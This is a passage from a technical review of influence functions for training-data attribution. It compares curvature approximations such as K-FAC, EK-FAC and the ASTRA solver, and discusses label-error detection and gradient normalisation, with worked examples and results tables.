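Hong and colleagues go from the exact Hessian to K-FAC, the crudest estimate they test, in four steps. The first step replaces the Hessian with the GGN, which drops the network's own curvature, R. This introduces little error when the model fits its training data well, or when the network is very wide, because a very wide network's outputs stay nearly linear in the parameters throughout training. If the activation functions are piecewise linear, such as ReLU, R has nonzero entries only between parameters in different layers.

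The second step makes the GGN block-diagonal by setting to zero every entry that links parameters in different layers. Inverting the matrix then only requires inverting each layer's block separately. The discarded entries are large when two layers affect the network's outputs in similar ways. Without them, the estimate can't represent how a change in one layer's parameters offsets or reinforces a change in another's.

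A single block can still be enormous. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has a trillion entries. K-FAC replaces the block with two matrices of a million entries each, using the fact that the gradient for the weight from input i to output j is a product aᵢsⱼ. Here aᵢ is the input and sⱼ is the gradient at the output, computed with a label drawn from the model's own predictions. (With the real labels, the same calculation gives a different matrix, the empirical Fisher.) The entries of the block are averages of products of four such numbers, and K-FAC assumes that inputs and output gradients are independent, so that it can average them separately:

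average of (aᵢaₖ × sⱼsₗ) ≈ (average of aᵢaₖ) × (average of sⱼsₗ)

Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, and the training set has two examples. The first example has inputs (2, 0) and an output gradient of 1. The second has inputs (0, 1) and an output gradient of 3. The weight gradients are then (2, 0) and (0, 3).

| Estimate | Curvature along the first weight | Curvature along the second weight |
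|---|---|---|
| Exact block | 2 | 4.5 |
| K-FAC | 10 | 2.5 |
| EK-FAC | 2 | 4.5 |

K-FAC multiplies the mean squared inputs, 2 and 0.5, by the mean squared output gradient, 5. It gets the steeper direction wrong because multiplying these averages doesn't account for the smaller input occurring with the larger output gradient.

EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but sets each eigenvalue to the mean squared gradient along its eigenvector. In the example, the eigenvectors are the two weight axes, so EK-FAC recovers the exact block. In a real layer, the true eigenvectors usually don't have K-FAC's product structure, and EK-FAC can't rotate K-FAC's eigenvectors to match them. Replacing the block-diagonal GGN with EK-FAC therefore loses the correct directions, and replacing EK-FAC with K-FAC also loses the correct curvature along K-FAC's eigenvectors.

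*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) notes that EK-FAC is provably at least as accurate as K-FAC when error is measured as the sum of squared differences between matrix entries. This guarantee applies to the matrix itself, but attribution uses its inverse. In practice, Wang and colleagues report that the eigenvalue correction improves influence estimates, while *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) found no clear gain from it in pretrained language models.

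### Simplifying the Hessian step by step

Hong and colleagues trained small networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. They used tanh activations, which are smooth curves, so that R would not vanish within layers. They varied the length of training (10, 100 or 1,000 epochs), the depth (1, 4 or 8 layers) and the width (32, 64 or 128 units per layer). The experiments on training length and depth used layers of 16 units. For each setting, they trained 50 models with different seeds on each of 100 random halves of the training data, for a total of 5,000 models. The widest network has about 9,600 parameters, few enough to compute the exact Hessian and all its eigenvalues.

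They ignored eigenvalues smaller than 0.0001 in absolute value and inverted the rest, including negative ones. They did this instead of damping because adding the same constant to every matrix would have distorted the differences between the matrices. They did not test how much the results depend on the 0.0001 threshold.

The exact Hessian had the highest LDS, and the GGN matched it or scored slightly lower. The block-diagonal GGN came next, followed by EK-FAC and then K-FAC. Longer training raised the scores and narrowed the gaps until the methods were close together at 1,000 epochs, so a better curvature estimate helped less when the network was near convergence. Greater depth lowered every method's score and widened the gaps. In deeper networks, cross-layer terms made up more of the GGN, and K-FAC's eigenvectors matched the true ones less well. Width had little effect.

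The exact Hessian's better results seem to conflict with Wei and colleagues' tests of further training, in which LiSSA always did worse with the exact Hessian than with the GGN. The solver may explain the difference. Each LiSSA step increases the error along a direction of negative curvature, whereas Hong and colleagues inverted the eigenvalues directly. The two studies also predicted different outcomes, since further training starts from the finished model and LDS uses models trained from scratch.

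### Which simplification costs the most

Hong and colleagues calculated how much each step contributes to the total increase in approximation error from the exact Hessian to K-FAC, and to the total drop in LDS. This table gives the shares, in per cent, for an eight-layer network.

| Step | Error, 10 epochs | LDS loss, 10 epochs | Error, 100 epochs | LDS loss, 100 epochs | Error, 1,000 epochs | LDS loss, 1,000 epochs |
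|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to GGN | 3.5 | 71.6 | 2.6 | 19.4 | 0.04 | 5.2 |
| GGN to block-diagonal GGN | 6.7 | 13.1 | 12.6 | 26.3 | 8.3 | 47.0 |
| Block-diagonal GGN to EK-FAC | 29.6 | −2.3 | 26.8 | 30.4 | 50.7 | 8.7 |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60.2 | 17.6 | 58.1 | 24.0 | 41.0 | 39.2 |

The one negative value means EK-FAC scored slightly higher than the block-diagonal GGN after 10 epochs. Each column sums to 100, so the numbers are shares of a gap and don't show how large the gap is. Dropping the links between layers caused nearly half of the LDS loss at 1,000 epochs, but the total loss was small by then.

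Hong and colleagues use different signs in different tables. For training length and depth, they write losses of LDS as negative numbers, which add up to −100 in each setting. Their table for width contains only positive numbers, which add up to +100. These must also be shares of a loss, because they report the same ordering of methods for width as for the other experiments. If the positive numbers were gains, LDS would rise as the estimate got cruder, which would contradict that ordering.

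Hong and colleagues conclude that K-FAC's wrong eigenvalues account for most of the error and most of the loss in attribution quality. Their tables support the claim about error better than the claim about attribution quality. Across the eight settings, the step from EK-FAC to K-FAC accounts for 35 to 70 per cent of the error but only 18 to 46 per cent of the LDS loss, and it causes the largest LDS loss in only two of them. In the other six, the largest loss comes from using the GGN, omitting the links between layers or using the wrong eigenvectors.

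After 10 epochs, the replacement of the Hessian by the GGN adds only 3.5 per cent of the error but causes 72 per cent of the LDS loss. R is large at this stage because the network's outputs are still far from their targets. Hong and colleagues warn that their LDS estimates are less certain for short training and deep networks, so the exact share may be unreliable. The way they measure error may also hide some of the damage. They apply the estimated inverse, Ĥ⁻¹, to each training gradient, multiply the result by the exact Hessian, and check how close it comes to the original gradient:

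error = average of ‖HĤ⁻¹g − g‖² / ‖g‖²

This measure gives little weight to directions where the gradients have small components, even if the inverse amplifies those directions strongly. Suppose the curvatures are 100 and 0.01 and the query and training gradients are both (1, 0.1). Halving the estimate of the smaller curvature produces a measured error of only 1 per cent but raises the influence score from 1.01 to 2.01.

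The study compares curvature estimates with one another, but neither its main experiments nor its appendices test the identity matrix, which would give the gradient dot product. Sindlinger and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that K-FAC and EK-FAC have a lower approximation error than the identity, but it doesn't make that comparison. The ordering of the five estimates doesn't show where the identity would fall either. In the two-weight example above, the true ratio of the first weight's curvature to the second's is 0.44, and K-FAC's estimate of 4 is further off than the identity's 1.

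### ASTRA: correcting EK-FAC's errors

Wang and colleagues approach the problem from the other direction. Their solver, ASTRA, uses EK-FAC to rescale each of LiSSA's steps, a technique known as preconditioning. If P is the EK-FAC matrix, G the GGN and q the query gradient, the update is

u ← u − α(P + λI)⁻¹ [(G + λI)u − q]

Each step estimates G from a random batch of training examples. The part in square brackets is zero when u = (G + λI)⁻¹q, for any P. Errors in EK-FAC can therefore slow the solver, but they don't change the solution it approaches. If the solver starts from zero with α = 1, its first step produces exactly the EK-FAC answer. In practice, ASTRA starts from the EK-FAC answer and uses the remaining steps to correct it.

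The two-parameter example from earlier, with curvatures of 100 and 1, shows why the rescaling helps. Without damping, each plain LiSSA step with step size α multiplies the remaining error in a direction of curvature σ by 1 − ασ. With the earlier step size of 0.009, it takes 510 steps to reduce the error in the flat direction to 1 per cent. Now suppose EK-FAC estimates the curvatures as 50 and 2, so each is wrong by a factor of two. Preconditioning changes the curvatures to 100/50 = 2 and 1/2 = 0.5. With α = 0.4, each step multiplies the errors by 0.2 and 0.8, and both fall below 1 per cent within 21 steps.

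Wang and colleagues tested ASTRA on two tabular regression tasks, two sets of small images with fully connected networks, CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-9, and GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They also trained for only three epochs on a version of FashionMNIST with 30 per cent random labels. They measured LDS on 100 random halves of each training set. EK-FAC and ASTRA used the same models, layers and damping, so any difference in LDS comes from how they compute the inverse. The damping came from SOURCE's formula, which avoids the extremely small value that may have worsened influence functions' results in SOURCE's original evaluation.

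With a single model, ASTRA influence functions reached an LDS of around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging over several models often raised it to 0.6. These influence functions beat EK-FAC in almost every setting and generally beat TracIn and TRAK, though Wang and colleagues did not run TRAK on GPT-2. TracIn used the same checkpoints as SOURCE, so a shortage of checkpoints doesn't explain its lower scores.

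The largest improvement came on CIFAR-10, where LDS rose from about 0.25 with EK-FAC to 0.6 with an ensemble using ASTRA. The model used there, ResNet-9, consists mostly of convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. For these layers, EK-FAC also assumes that gradients at different positions are uncorrelated and that their statistics don't depend on position. ASTRA removes the resulting error. That error may also explain why SOURCE, which uses EK-FAC, did not come first on this task in its original evaluation.

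Ensembles generally helped ASTRA more than EK-FAC. On FashionMNIST, the advantage of ASTRA's more accurate inverse became much clearer after averaging over several models. Wang and colleagues suggest that different errors limit the score in different settings. If random variation between training runs is the main problem, a better inverse for one run can't improve the score much until averaging reduces that variation.

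They also used ASTRA inside SOURCE. Attribution improved when they more accurately calculated the parameter shift that an example creates in each segment, but they found no evidence that it improved when they more accurately calculated how much of an earlier shift remained.

### How far the solver gets from the dot product

Wang and colleagues plot LDS as each solver runs on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and the Concrete dataset. These plots are the closest thing to a controlled test of the dot product. Plain LiSSA starts from the query gradient, so the first point on its curve is the LDS of the gradient dot product. The model, the query and the training gradients stay the same from then on, so any later gain comes from applying the inverse curvature.

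LDS climbs slowly from that starting point under plain LiSSA, whereas ASTRA usually converges in fewer than 200 steps. Plain LiSSA's best step size varied from 0.01 to 1 between datasets, and its LDS was very sensitive to the choice. For ASTRA, a step size of 0.01 worked on all four datasets.

These curves fill only a small part of the gap that Hong and colleagues leave. Each curve averages ten seeds for one arbitrarily chosen query, and Wang and colleagues don't report the dot product's average LDS over their full sets of queries. The curves therefore support the claim that the inverse improves on the dot product for these models, but they don't give a reliable figure for the typical gain.

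### Why flat directions matter

Wang and colleagues then asked which directions the improvement comes from. They used EK-FAC's eigenvectors to define five nested sets of directions for networks trained on MNIST and FashionMNIST. The smallest set contained only directions with curvature above 0.1, and each larger set lowered the threshold by a factor of ten, down to 0.00001. They projected the solvers' intermediate answers onto each set, computed attribution scores from each projection alone and measured the LDS.

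Scores that used only the steep directions had a much lower LDS. The solvers converged in the steep directions first, and LDS kept rising as they converged in progressively flatter ones. Plain LiSSA was especially slow in the flatter directions, so the implicit damping from stopping it early lowers LDS in practice.

The size of this effect depends partly on the damping. Wang and colleagues set λ to 0.0001 for this experiment so that the flat directions would be visible. At that setting, the inverse multiplies a direction with curvature 0.00001 by about 900 times as much as one with curvature 0.1. With the damping from their main MNIST experiment, 0.0052, the ratio is about 20. Flat directions still count for more than they do in the dot product, but they contribute less at ordinary damping than in the projection experiment.

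The result is also compatible with the success of LoRIF, Li and colleagues' method, which estimates curvature only in the steepest directions and still predicts retraining well. Li and colleagues explain that ignoring the flatter directions does little harm because the curvature correction is small there and the training gradients lie mostly outside them. But LoRIF leaves these directions out of the correction only, while Wang and colleagues' projection removes them from the score altogether. The two-parameter example with λ = 10 shows the difference.

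| Score | Example a | Example b | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 10 | 2 | a |
| Damped influence function | 0.09 | 0.18 | b |
| Correct only the steep direction, keep both | 0.09 | 0.20 | b |
| Keep only the steep direction | 0.09 | 0 | a |

Correcting only the steep direction gives nearly the right scores. In the flat direction, the damping is much larger than the curvature, so dividing by 10 instead of 11 makes little difference. Deleting the flat direction, however, removes all of b's influence. A method can therefore save a lot of computation by leaving flat directions at their dot-product weight, as long as it keeps them in the score.

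### Cost and scale

For a layer with a million weights and as many inputs as outputs, finding all the eigenvectors takes on the order of a billion operations with EK-FAC and a billion billion with the exact block. ASTRA reuses EK-FAC's fit but runs its solver again for each query. On GPT-2, it took 300 steps with 16 text sequences each, or 4,800 sequences per query, slightly more than the 4,656 in the whole fine-tuning set. On MNIST, it took 200 steps with 256 images each, or more than eight passes over the 6,144 training images. With a much larger training set, the same number of steps would take little computation compared with calculating every example's gradient, which influence functions and dot products both require.

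Plain LiSSA can run on larger models if the damping is high. Klochkov and Liu state that their code can run it on 7-billion-parameter language models using four A100 GPUs, though the largest model for which they report LiSSA results has 1.3 billion parameters. They recommend between 150 and 2,000 steps for the five models they analysed, assuming a damping of 5. Under their rule, the number of steps is inversely proportional to the damping, so the 7-billion-parameter Llama-1 would need about 400,000 steps at λ = 0.01. They found that very small batches can stop LiSSA from converging. For ResNet-18 they recommend at least 100 images per step, and averaging ten runs with 10 images per step converged more slowly than one run with 100, although both used the same amount of data. Early implementations of influence functions sometimes used a single training example per step, which may have contributed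 to their poor results.

Testing whether a more accurate curvature estimate improves LDS is harder still, because LDS requires so many retrained models. Even for GPT-2, Wang and colleagues computed influence only for the fully connected layers, not the attention layers. Their study and the one by Hong and colleagues show that a better estimate improves LDS for networks up to the size of GPT-2, but researchers who use larger models have to choose an estimate without such a test.

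*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) compares curvature estimates for fine-tuned image-and-text models with about 2 billion parameters, using about 600 million of them in the influence calculation. With the exact Hessian, conjugate gradients repeatedly encountered negative curvature. The largest influence score grew from 0.19 after 10 iterations to 3.31 after 160, and the ten most influential training examples were entirely different at those two points. The GGN avoided negative curvature, but the solver still failed to converge reliably, even with heavy damping.

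Applying the inverse of an empirical Fisher matrix built from 32 training examples barely changed the query gradient. The cosine similarity between the gradient before and after was 0.987, so the scores were close to plain dot products. Thirty-two gradients can correct at most 32 directions out of 600 million, and damping scales all the others equally. Because the matrix did so little, separate groups of 32 examples gave almost identical rankings, with a correlation of 0.993. This stability and the solver's tiny error made the matrix appear to work much better. Other studies could also compare the query gradient before and after applying the inverse to detect when an influence function has turned into a dot product. The check takes little compute, since it needs no retraining.

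The paper uses EK-FAC, which closely matched the exact calculation in small test cases, but it doesn't check the resulting attributions by retraining. To save computation, it also applies EK-FAC only to the training examples with the largest gradient dot products. If such a filter kept only one example in the two-parameter case, it would keep a and discard b, so b would be excluded whichever curvature estimate was applied afterward.

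## Finding mislabelled examples and retrieving examples of the same class

Many people use attribution scores only to clean a dataset or to show a user training examples that resemble the one the model has just classified. First-order scores often do as well as influence functions on these tasks, and gradient cosine similarity does much better at retrieving similar examples. But these tasks are less demanding than predicting how a retrained model would behave, and a method can do well on them while badly misjudging how much each example affected the model.

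### Two ways to find wrong labels

The first way to find mislabelled examples is self-influence, which Koh and Liang describe as an estimate of the loss the model would incur on an example if that example were left out of training. Gradient cosine similarity can't be used for this because it gives every example a self-influence of 1. The dot product gives ‖g‖² and the influence function gives gᵀH⁻¹g, which can rank examples differently. In the earlier two-parameter example, with curvatures of 100 and 1, the self-influences of a and b are 100 and 4 under the dot product, but 1 and 4 under the influence function.

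The second way needs a small validation set with labels known to be correct. It uses the sum of the validation examples' loss gradients as the query gradient. Training examples with the most negative scores raise the validation loss most, so the method flags them as possibly mislabelled.

A classifier's last layer shows why both methods work. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, derive the dot product for logistic regression, and the same formula holds for the last layer of a neural network if x is that layer's input:

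q · g = (r′ · r)(x′ · x)

Here r is the residual, the model's predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the given label and 0 elsewhere. Primed symbols refer to the query.

Suppose a model gives a training photograph of a dog a 90 per cent probability of being a dog. The validation set has one dog and one cat, and the model gives each correct label a probability of 80 per cent. The training dog's features have a dot product of 0.9 with the validation dog's, 0.1 with the cat's and 1 with themselves.

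| Label on the training dog | Score with validation dog | Score with validation cat | Total | Self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.036 | −0.004 | 0.032 | 0.02 |
| "cat" | −0.324 | 0.036 | −0.288 | 1.62 |

Both methods identify the wrong label without a curvature matrix. If the network has memorised the error and gives the mislabelled dog a 99 per cent probability of being a cat, the example's self-influence falls to 0.0002, below that of the correctly labelled dog. Its validation score moves closer to zero but remains negative, at −0.0032.

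### Early tests with planted errors

Koh and Liang flipped the labels of a random 10 per cent of 4,147 emails, trained a logistic regression spam filter on all the emails, and simulated a person checking them in order of self-influence. Over 40 repetitions, the simulated person found the flipped labels sooner this way than by checking in order of training loss or at random.

The comparison with training loss is useful because the squared gradient length in logistic regression mostly reflects the loss. The influence function also scores emails higher when their words are rare in the rest of the data, since other emails do little to constrain the weights on those words. This probably helps it find errors that the model has partly memorised. But Koh and Liang did not test the dot product, so their result doesn't show how much the inverse Hessian contributed.

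Pruthi and colleagues planted errors that were harder to spot by training a model on clean data, then changing 10 per cent of the labels to the incorrect class with the highest predicted probability. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-56, checking the first 20 per cent of TracIn's self-influence ranking uncovered more than 80 per cent of the errors. Checking the same share of an influence function's ranking uncovered less than 50 per cent, although Pruthi and colleagues computed the inverse Hessian of the last layer directly.

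This gap may have little to do with curvature. TracIn used a checkpoint from every 30 epochs, while the influence function used only the final network, which fitted 99.6 per cent of the training labels, including nearly all the wrong ones. Earlier checkpoints could reveal errors that the network had not yet memorised. TracIn also found different errors at different checkpoints, with more mislabelled deer and frogs at epoch 30 and more mislabelled trucks at epoch 150.

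TracIn also outperformed the influence function on handwritten digits, where memorisation is a less likely explanation because the network fitted only about 90 per cent of the labels. In that experiment, Pruthi and colleagues had to estimate the influence function with a randomised method that gave noisy scores and sometimes failed to converge. Neither experiment compares the two scores at the same checkpoint using a reliable inverse Hessian.

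Kwon and colleagues used the validation method to test DataInf on the four text-classification datasets from their comparison with exact influence, again with 20 per cent of labels flipped. Their metric, AUC, is the probability that a method ranks a random mislabelled example as more harmful than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. DataInf had a higher AUC than the dot product and LiSSA on all four datasets.

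Computing the damped influence function exactly worked about as well as DataInf overall and sometimes worse, so a more accurate influence score wasn't reliably more useful on this task. Kwon and colleagues suggest that correctly labelled examples near the boundary between classes can also have a large influence, which makes them look mislabelled. They also suspect that the damping may have hurt the exact calculation.

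DataInf's advantage over the dot product may come from how it weights layers, apart from the rest of its curvature correction. Kwon and colleagues set each layer's damping to a tenth of the average squared gradient per parameter in that layer, and DataInf divides the layer's score by that damping. Layers with large gradients therefore count for less than they do in the plain dot product. This weighting is itself a very crude curvature correction, with one number per layer. Kwon and colleagues did not include a dot product with the same layer weights, which would show how much of the gain the weighting accounts for.

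The task has since become a standard test for approximate influence functions. *HyperINF* (2024) repeats it with larger LoRA matrices, and *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) uses it to test ways of compressing gradients. The second paper limits LiSSA to 10 iterations, as Kwon and colleagues did, so LiSSA's results on this test are weak evidence of how well influence functions can perform.

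### Removing the worst 5 per cent of real image data

The labelling errors people make may differ from random flips. *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions* tests attribution scores on CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, which pair the 50,000 CIFAR training images with labels from paid annotators, and on Animal-10N, a set of animal photographs with noisy labels. In the three versions of CIFAR-10N, 9 per cent of labels are wrong when chosen by majority vote among three annotators, 17 per cent when taken from the first annotator alone, and 40 per cent when the worst label is chosen for each image.

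The experiment fine-tunes a ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet, scores every training image, removes the 5 per cent scored as most harmful, and retrains on the rest. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Method | CIFAR-10N, majority | CIFAR-10N, first | CIFAR-10N, worst | CIFAR-100N | Animal-10N | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 91.62 | 90.25 | 85.66 | 56.41 | 80.54 | 80.90 |
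| Dot product | 92.42 | 90.82 | 86.31 | 60.59 | 81.19 | 82.27 |
| LiSSA | 92.13 | 90.98 | 85.97 | 59.24 | 81.93 | 82.05 |
| EK-FAC | 91.76 | 90.47 | 83.25 | 59.91 | 80.89 | 81.26 |
| DataInf | 91.88 | 90.79 | 86.22 | 58.40 | 81.60 | 81.78 |
| TracIn, several checkpoints | 90.48 | 88.09 | 85.18 | 56.47 | 80.12 | 80.07 |
| Self-influence, dot product | 92.03 | 90.43 | 86.00 | 61.99 | 81.82 | 82.45 |
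| Self-influence, LiSSA | 91.91 | 90.66 | 85.73 | 61.56 | 81.23 | 82.22 |

The dot product beats LiSSA by 0.22 points on average, but only because of CIFAR-100N. Without that dataset, LiSSA would lead by 0.07. On the three versions of CIFAR-10N, the two methods differ by 0.16 to 0.34 points, and the standard deviations between runs range from 0.08 to 0.47, so these differences could easily be noise. The differences are clear on the other two datasets. The dot product leads by 1.35 points on CIFAR-100N and LiSSA leads by 0.74 on Animal-10N, with standard deviations below 0.4 on both.

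EK-FAC scores lower than the dot product on every dataset, by an average of 1.01 points. Most of that gap comes from the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, where removing the images selected with EK-FAC left the model worse than removing none. In contrast, EK-FAC predicts the results of retraining well.

Self-influence without curvature is the squared gradient length, which beats LiSSA self-influence on four of the five datasets, though by only 0.24 points on average. It also has a slightly higher average than the dot product with the validation set, and it needs no clean labels. Someone who only wants to remove suspicious images could therefore start with the squared gradient length.

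The results are closer still with other networks. With a Vision Transformer, the dot product averaged 69.28 per cent on three of the datasets, LiSSA 69.07 and EK-FAC 68.85. With an MLP-Mixer, the dot product was marginally the lowest at 61.55, compared with 61.58 for LiSSA and 61.65 for EK-FAC.

An ensemble had the highest average with the ResNet-34, 82.93. It averages dot products over five copies of the model, each altered by dropout, which randomly sets parameters to zero. The paper attributes the result to the diversity of the copies. However, it reports identical accuracies and standard deviations for dropout rates of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, which is surprising if dropout makes the copies differ.

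### How much faster the dot product is

On CIFAR-10N, the dot product took 0.03 seconds, LiSSA 7.67 and EK-FAC 22.54. From these times, the paper describes its method as more than 100 times faster than influence functions. But the times exclude computing the gradients, which all three methods need and which took about 65 seconds. With that step included, the totals are about 65 seconds for the dot product, 73 for LiSSA and 88 for EK-FAC. The large speedup matters only to someone who already has the gradients and wants to reuse them for many queries.

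The running times also suggest that the scores used only the network's last layer. The dot product took about nine times as long on CIFAR-100N as on CIFAR-10N, although the two datasets have the same number of images and the networks differ only in the last layer, which has ten times as many outputs for CIFAR-100N. The cross-entropy loss is convex in the parameters of the last layer, so the Hessian for that layer has no negative eigenvalues. If the scores did use only that layer, negative curvature can't explain why LiSSA and EK-FAC failed to beat the dot product.

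Another experiment in the paper uses logistic regression, where the whole loss is convex, to measure how well changes to the training data protect a classifier against an attacker who alters test examples. When the defender flipped the labels of training examples that looked harmful, average accuracy over three datasets was 78.38 per cent with the dot product, 78.26 with EK-FAC and 76.02 with LiSSA. The near-tie between the dot product and EK-FAC shows again that curvature adds little on this kind of task. LiSSA's average was lower mostly because of one dataset, and it had the best result on another.

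### Whether the sign is enough

*Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions* explains these results with the earlier argument that most users need only the sign of an example's influence. The dog example above supports this argument in the case of label errors. The residuals of the mislabelled dog and the validation dog point in opposite directions, which makes their term negative, and this term outweighs the positive one from the cat because the two dogs have similar features.

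The removal experiment doesn't test the argument, though, because it removes a fixed 5 per cent of the images however many have negative scores. In the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, about 20,100 labels are wrong, but the experiment removes only 2,500 images. A method that gave every image the right sign but ordered the harmful ones at random would not necessarily do well, because the result depends on which images it ranks as most harmful. A direct test would compare each score's sign with the measured effect of removing that example.

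For a single query, the gradient dot product can have the wrong sign even in a simple model. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and computed influence with and without the inverse Hessian. Without it, every training image with the same label as the query was scored as helpful and every other image as harmful. This happens because pixel values are never negative, so x′ · x can't be negative, and the sign of the score depends only on the labels. With the inverse Hessian, many images with the query's own label were scored as harmful. Influence functions closely match the results of leave-one-out retraining for logistic regression, so their signs are more trustworthy than the dot product's.

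The argument about signs is stronger when the validation set has many images from every class, because the total then depends on which images the training example resembles. The argument is therefore more convincing for finding label errors than for explaining one prediction.

The paper warns that the dot product can fail on a model that is far from trained, and the last-layer formula shows one way this can happen. If the network hasn't learned features that separate dogs from cats, the mislabelled dog may have a similarity of 0.5 to both validation images. Its two scores are then −0.18 and 0.18, which sum to zero.

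Multi-checkpoint TracIn's results fit this warning. Removing the images it chose lowered accuracy on four of the five datasets. The paper argues that conflicting scores from different checkpoints can cancel when summed, but it doesn't test the checkpoints one at a time, so uninformative early checkpoints could also be the cause. Both explanations are consistent with TracIn's success in Pruthi and colleagues' tests, which used self-influence. Self-influence sums squared gradient lengths, so scores from different checkpoints can't cancel.

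### How normalisation handles long gradients

Long gradients help to reveal wrong labels, but they make it harder to find training examples that resemble a query. The query's gradient is the same in every comparison, so the dot product ranks training examples by the length of their gradients times the cosine with the query's. Suppose a typical training photograph has a gradient of length 1 and a cosine of 0.9 with the query, while an outlier has a gradient of length 50 and a cosine of 0.05. The products are 0.9 and 2.5, so the outlier ranks higher, and it will rank near the top for any query whose gradient has even a small positive cosine with its own. Gradient cosine similarity ignores gradient length, so it ranks the typical photograph higher, with 0.9 against 0.05.

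Hanawa and colleagues observed this on CIFAR-10, where the dot product and the influence function selected only the very few training images with extremely long gradients as most relevant. The inverse Hessian doesn't remove the problem because an influence function is also a dot product, taken in the whitened coordinates described earlier. The squared length of an example's gradient in those coordinates is its self-influence, so mislabelled examples dominate there as well.

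An ordinary influence score is based on the same change in weight for every training example, even if this shifts the model much further for some examples than for others. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) normalises the influence function by limiting the shift instead, and ranks examples by how much they can change the query's loss within that limit.

Changing an example's weight by ε moves the parameters by about −εH⁻¹g. If the shift can't be longer than δ, the largest allowed ε is δ/‖H⁻¹g‖, and the query's loss changes by up to δ times

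|qᵀH⁻¹g| / ‖H⁻¹g‖

A second version limits the expected squared change in the model's losses instead of the distance its parameters move. It divides by the square root of self-influence:

|qᵀH⁻¹g| / √(gᵀH⁻¹g)

This is the cosine similarity of the whitened gradients, apart from the absolute value and a factor that depends only on the query. It keeps the curvature correction but discards the length. TrackStar also scales its gradients to unit length.

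Barshan and colleagues found the most helpful training image for each of 10,000 test images, using logistic regression on handwritten digits and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The table gives results for the second version of relative influence.

| Model and score | Distinct images chosen | Average probability of their own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, influence function | 2,704 | 0.17 |
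| Digits, relative influence | 8,776 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10, influence function | 2,279 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10, relative influence | 8,336 | 0.93 |

The plain influence function repeatedly returned the same few images, mostly ones that were hard for the model to classify. In a model that classified surnames by language, influence functions matched the Russian name "Vasyukov" with Russian names that the model had misclassified as Japanese, such as "Bakai" and "Jugai". The first version of relative influence returned names such as "Gasyukov" and "Tzarakov". Barshan and colleagues think the second list explains the prediction better to an ordinary user, but that someone debugging the model may want to see both.

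### Retrieving the same class and subclass

Hanawa and colleagues proposed two tests of whether an explanation is sensible. The same-class test checks whether the top-ranked training example belongs to the class that the model predicted for the query. The same-subclass test randomly merges the original classes into two groups and trains a model to predict only the group. It then checks whether the top-ranked example comes from the query's original class. If cats and trucks are in the same group, the top-ranked example for a cat image should be another cat, not a truck.

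Both tests used logistic regression and small neural networks on two image, two text and two tabular datasets, with 500 test examples and ten repetitions for each. The table gives average success rates. The last row is a baseline that uses the cosine similarity between the outputs of all the network's hidden layers instead of gradients.

| Score | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.701 | 0.403 |
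| Gradient cosine similarity | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Influence function | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Relative influence | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Hidden-layer cosine similarity | 0.871 | 0.738 |

According to *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024), random scores would succeed at a rate of one over the number of classes, or 0.10 to 0.25 for these datasets. Normalisation improves both the dot product and the influence function by a wide margin. Adding the inverse Hessian lowers the success rate with or without normalisation. Hanawa and colleagues recommend gradient cosine similarity.

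Errors in computing the inverse Hessian probably explain part of the poor results. On CIFAR-10, relative influence passed the same-class test only 12 or 13 per cent of the time, close to chance. When Hanawa and colleagues used the Fisher information matrix to estimate curvature, the normalised score passed 99 per cent of the time for logistic regression on the same data. For logistic regression, the Hessian and the Fisher matrix are equal if the Fisher matrix uses labels drawn from the model's predictions, so such a large gap must come from how they computed the two scores. Barshan and colleagues found that scores based on the two matrices retrieved similar examples. Averaged over all the datasets, the normalised Fisher score passed the same-class test about 96 per cent of the time, so curvature itself seems to do little harm once the gradients are normalised.

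Kwon and colleagues found a case where DataInf, a score with a curvature correction, retrieves examples of the right class much better than the dot product. They fine-tuned Llama-2-13B-chat on ten types of maths problem, with 90 training examples of each, and counted how many of the 90 top-ranked examples were of the same type as the query. The share was 26 per cent for the dot product and nearly 100 per cent for DataInf. For images in three styles, generated by a fine-tuned diffusion model, the shares were 53 and 69 per cent.

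LiSSA was so unstable on these tasks that it sometimes produced invalid values. After Kwon and colleagues rescaled the gradients, it behaved like the dot product. DataInf again had the advantage of its layer weights. Kwon and colleagues did not test gradient cosine similarity, and normalising the gradients might have closed much of the gap, as it did for Hanawa and colleagues.

### Why success here doesn't show that a score predicts retraining

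A score that gave 1 to every training example with the query's predicted label and 0 to the rest would always pass the same-class test without using the model's parameters. Gradient cosine similarity contains much of the same label information. For logistic regression, it equals the cosine of the two residuals times the cosine of the two inputs, and the first factor is never negative when the labels match. In the subclass test, where matching labels is not enough to pass, comparing hidden-layer activations works almost as well as comparing gradients. Hanawa and colleagues present both tests as minimum requirements for explanations that users will find plausible, and don't claim that the tests measure an example's effect on training.

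A surprising training example can have a real effect. Barshan and colleagues removed the top-ranked training image for each of 100 test digits, retrained their logistic regression with the same random seed, and measured how much the loss on the test digit rose.

| Image removed | Rise in query loss | Distance the parameters moved |
|---|---|---|
| Top by influence function | 0.0106 | 0.039 |
| Top by relative influence | 0.0086 | 0.004 |
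| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 | 0.003 |

The odd-looking images that influence functions selected affected the query at least as much as the intuitive ones. The first two rows differ by less than the standard errors of 0.002 to 0.003, so the experiment doesn't show that normalisation made the selection worse. However, the plain influence function selected images that affected the whole model far more, which relative influence is meant to avoid.

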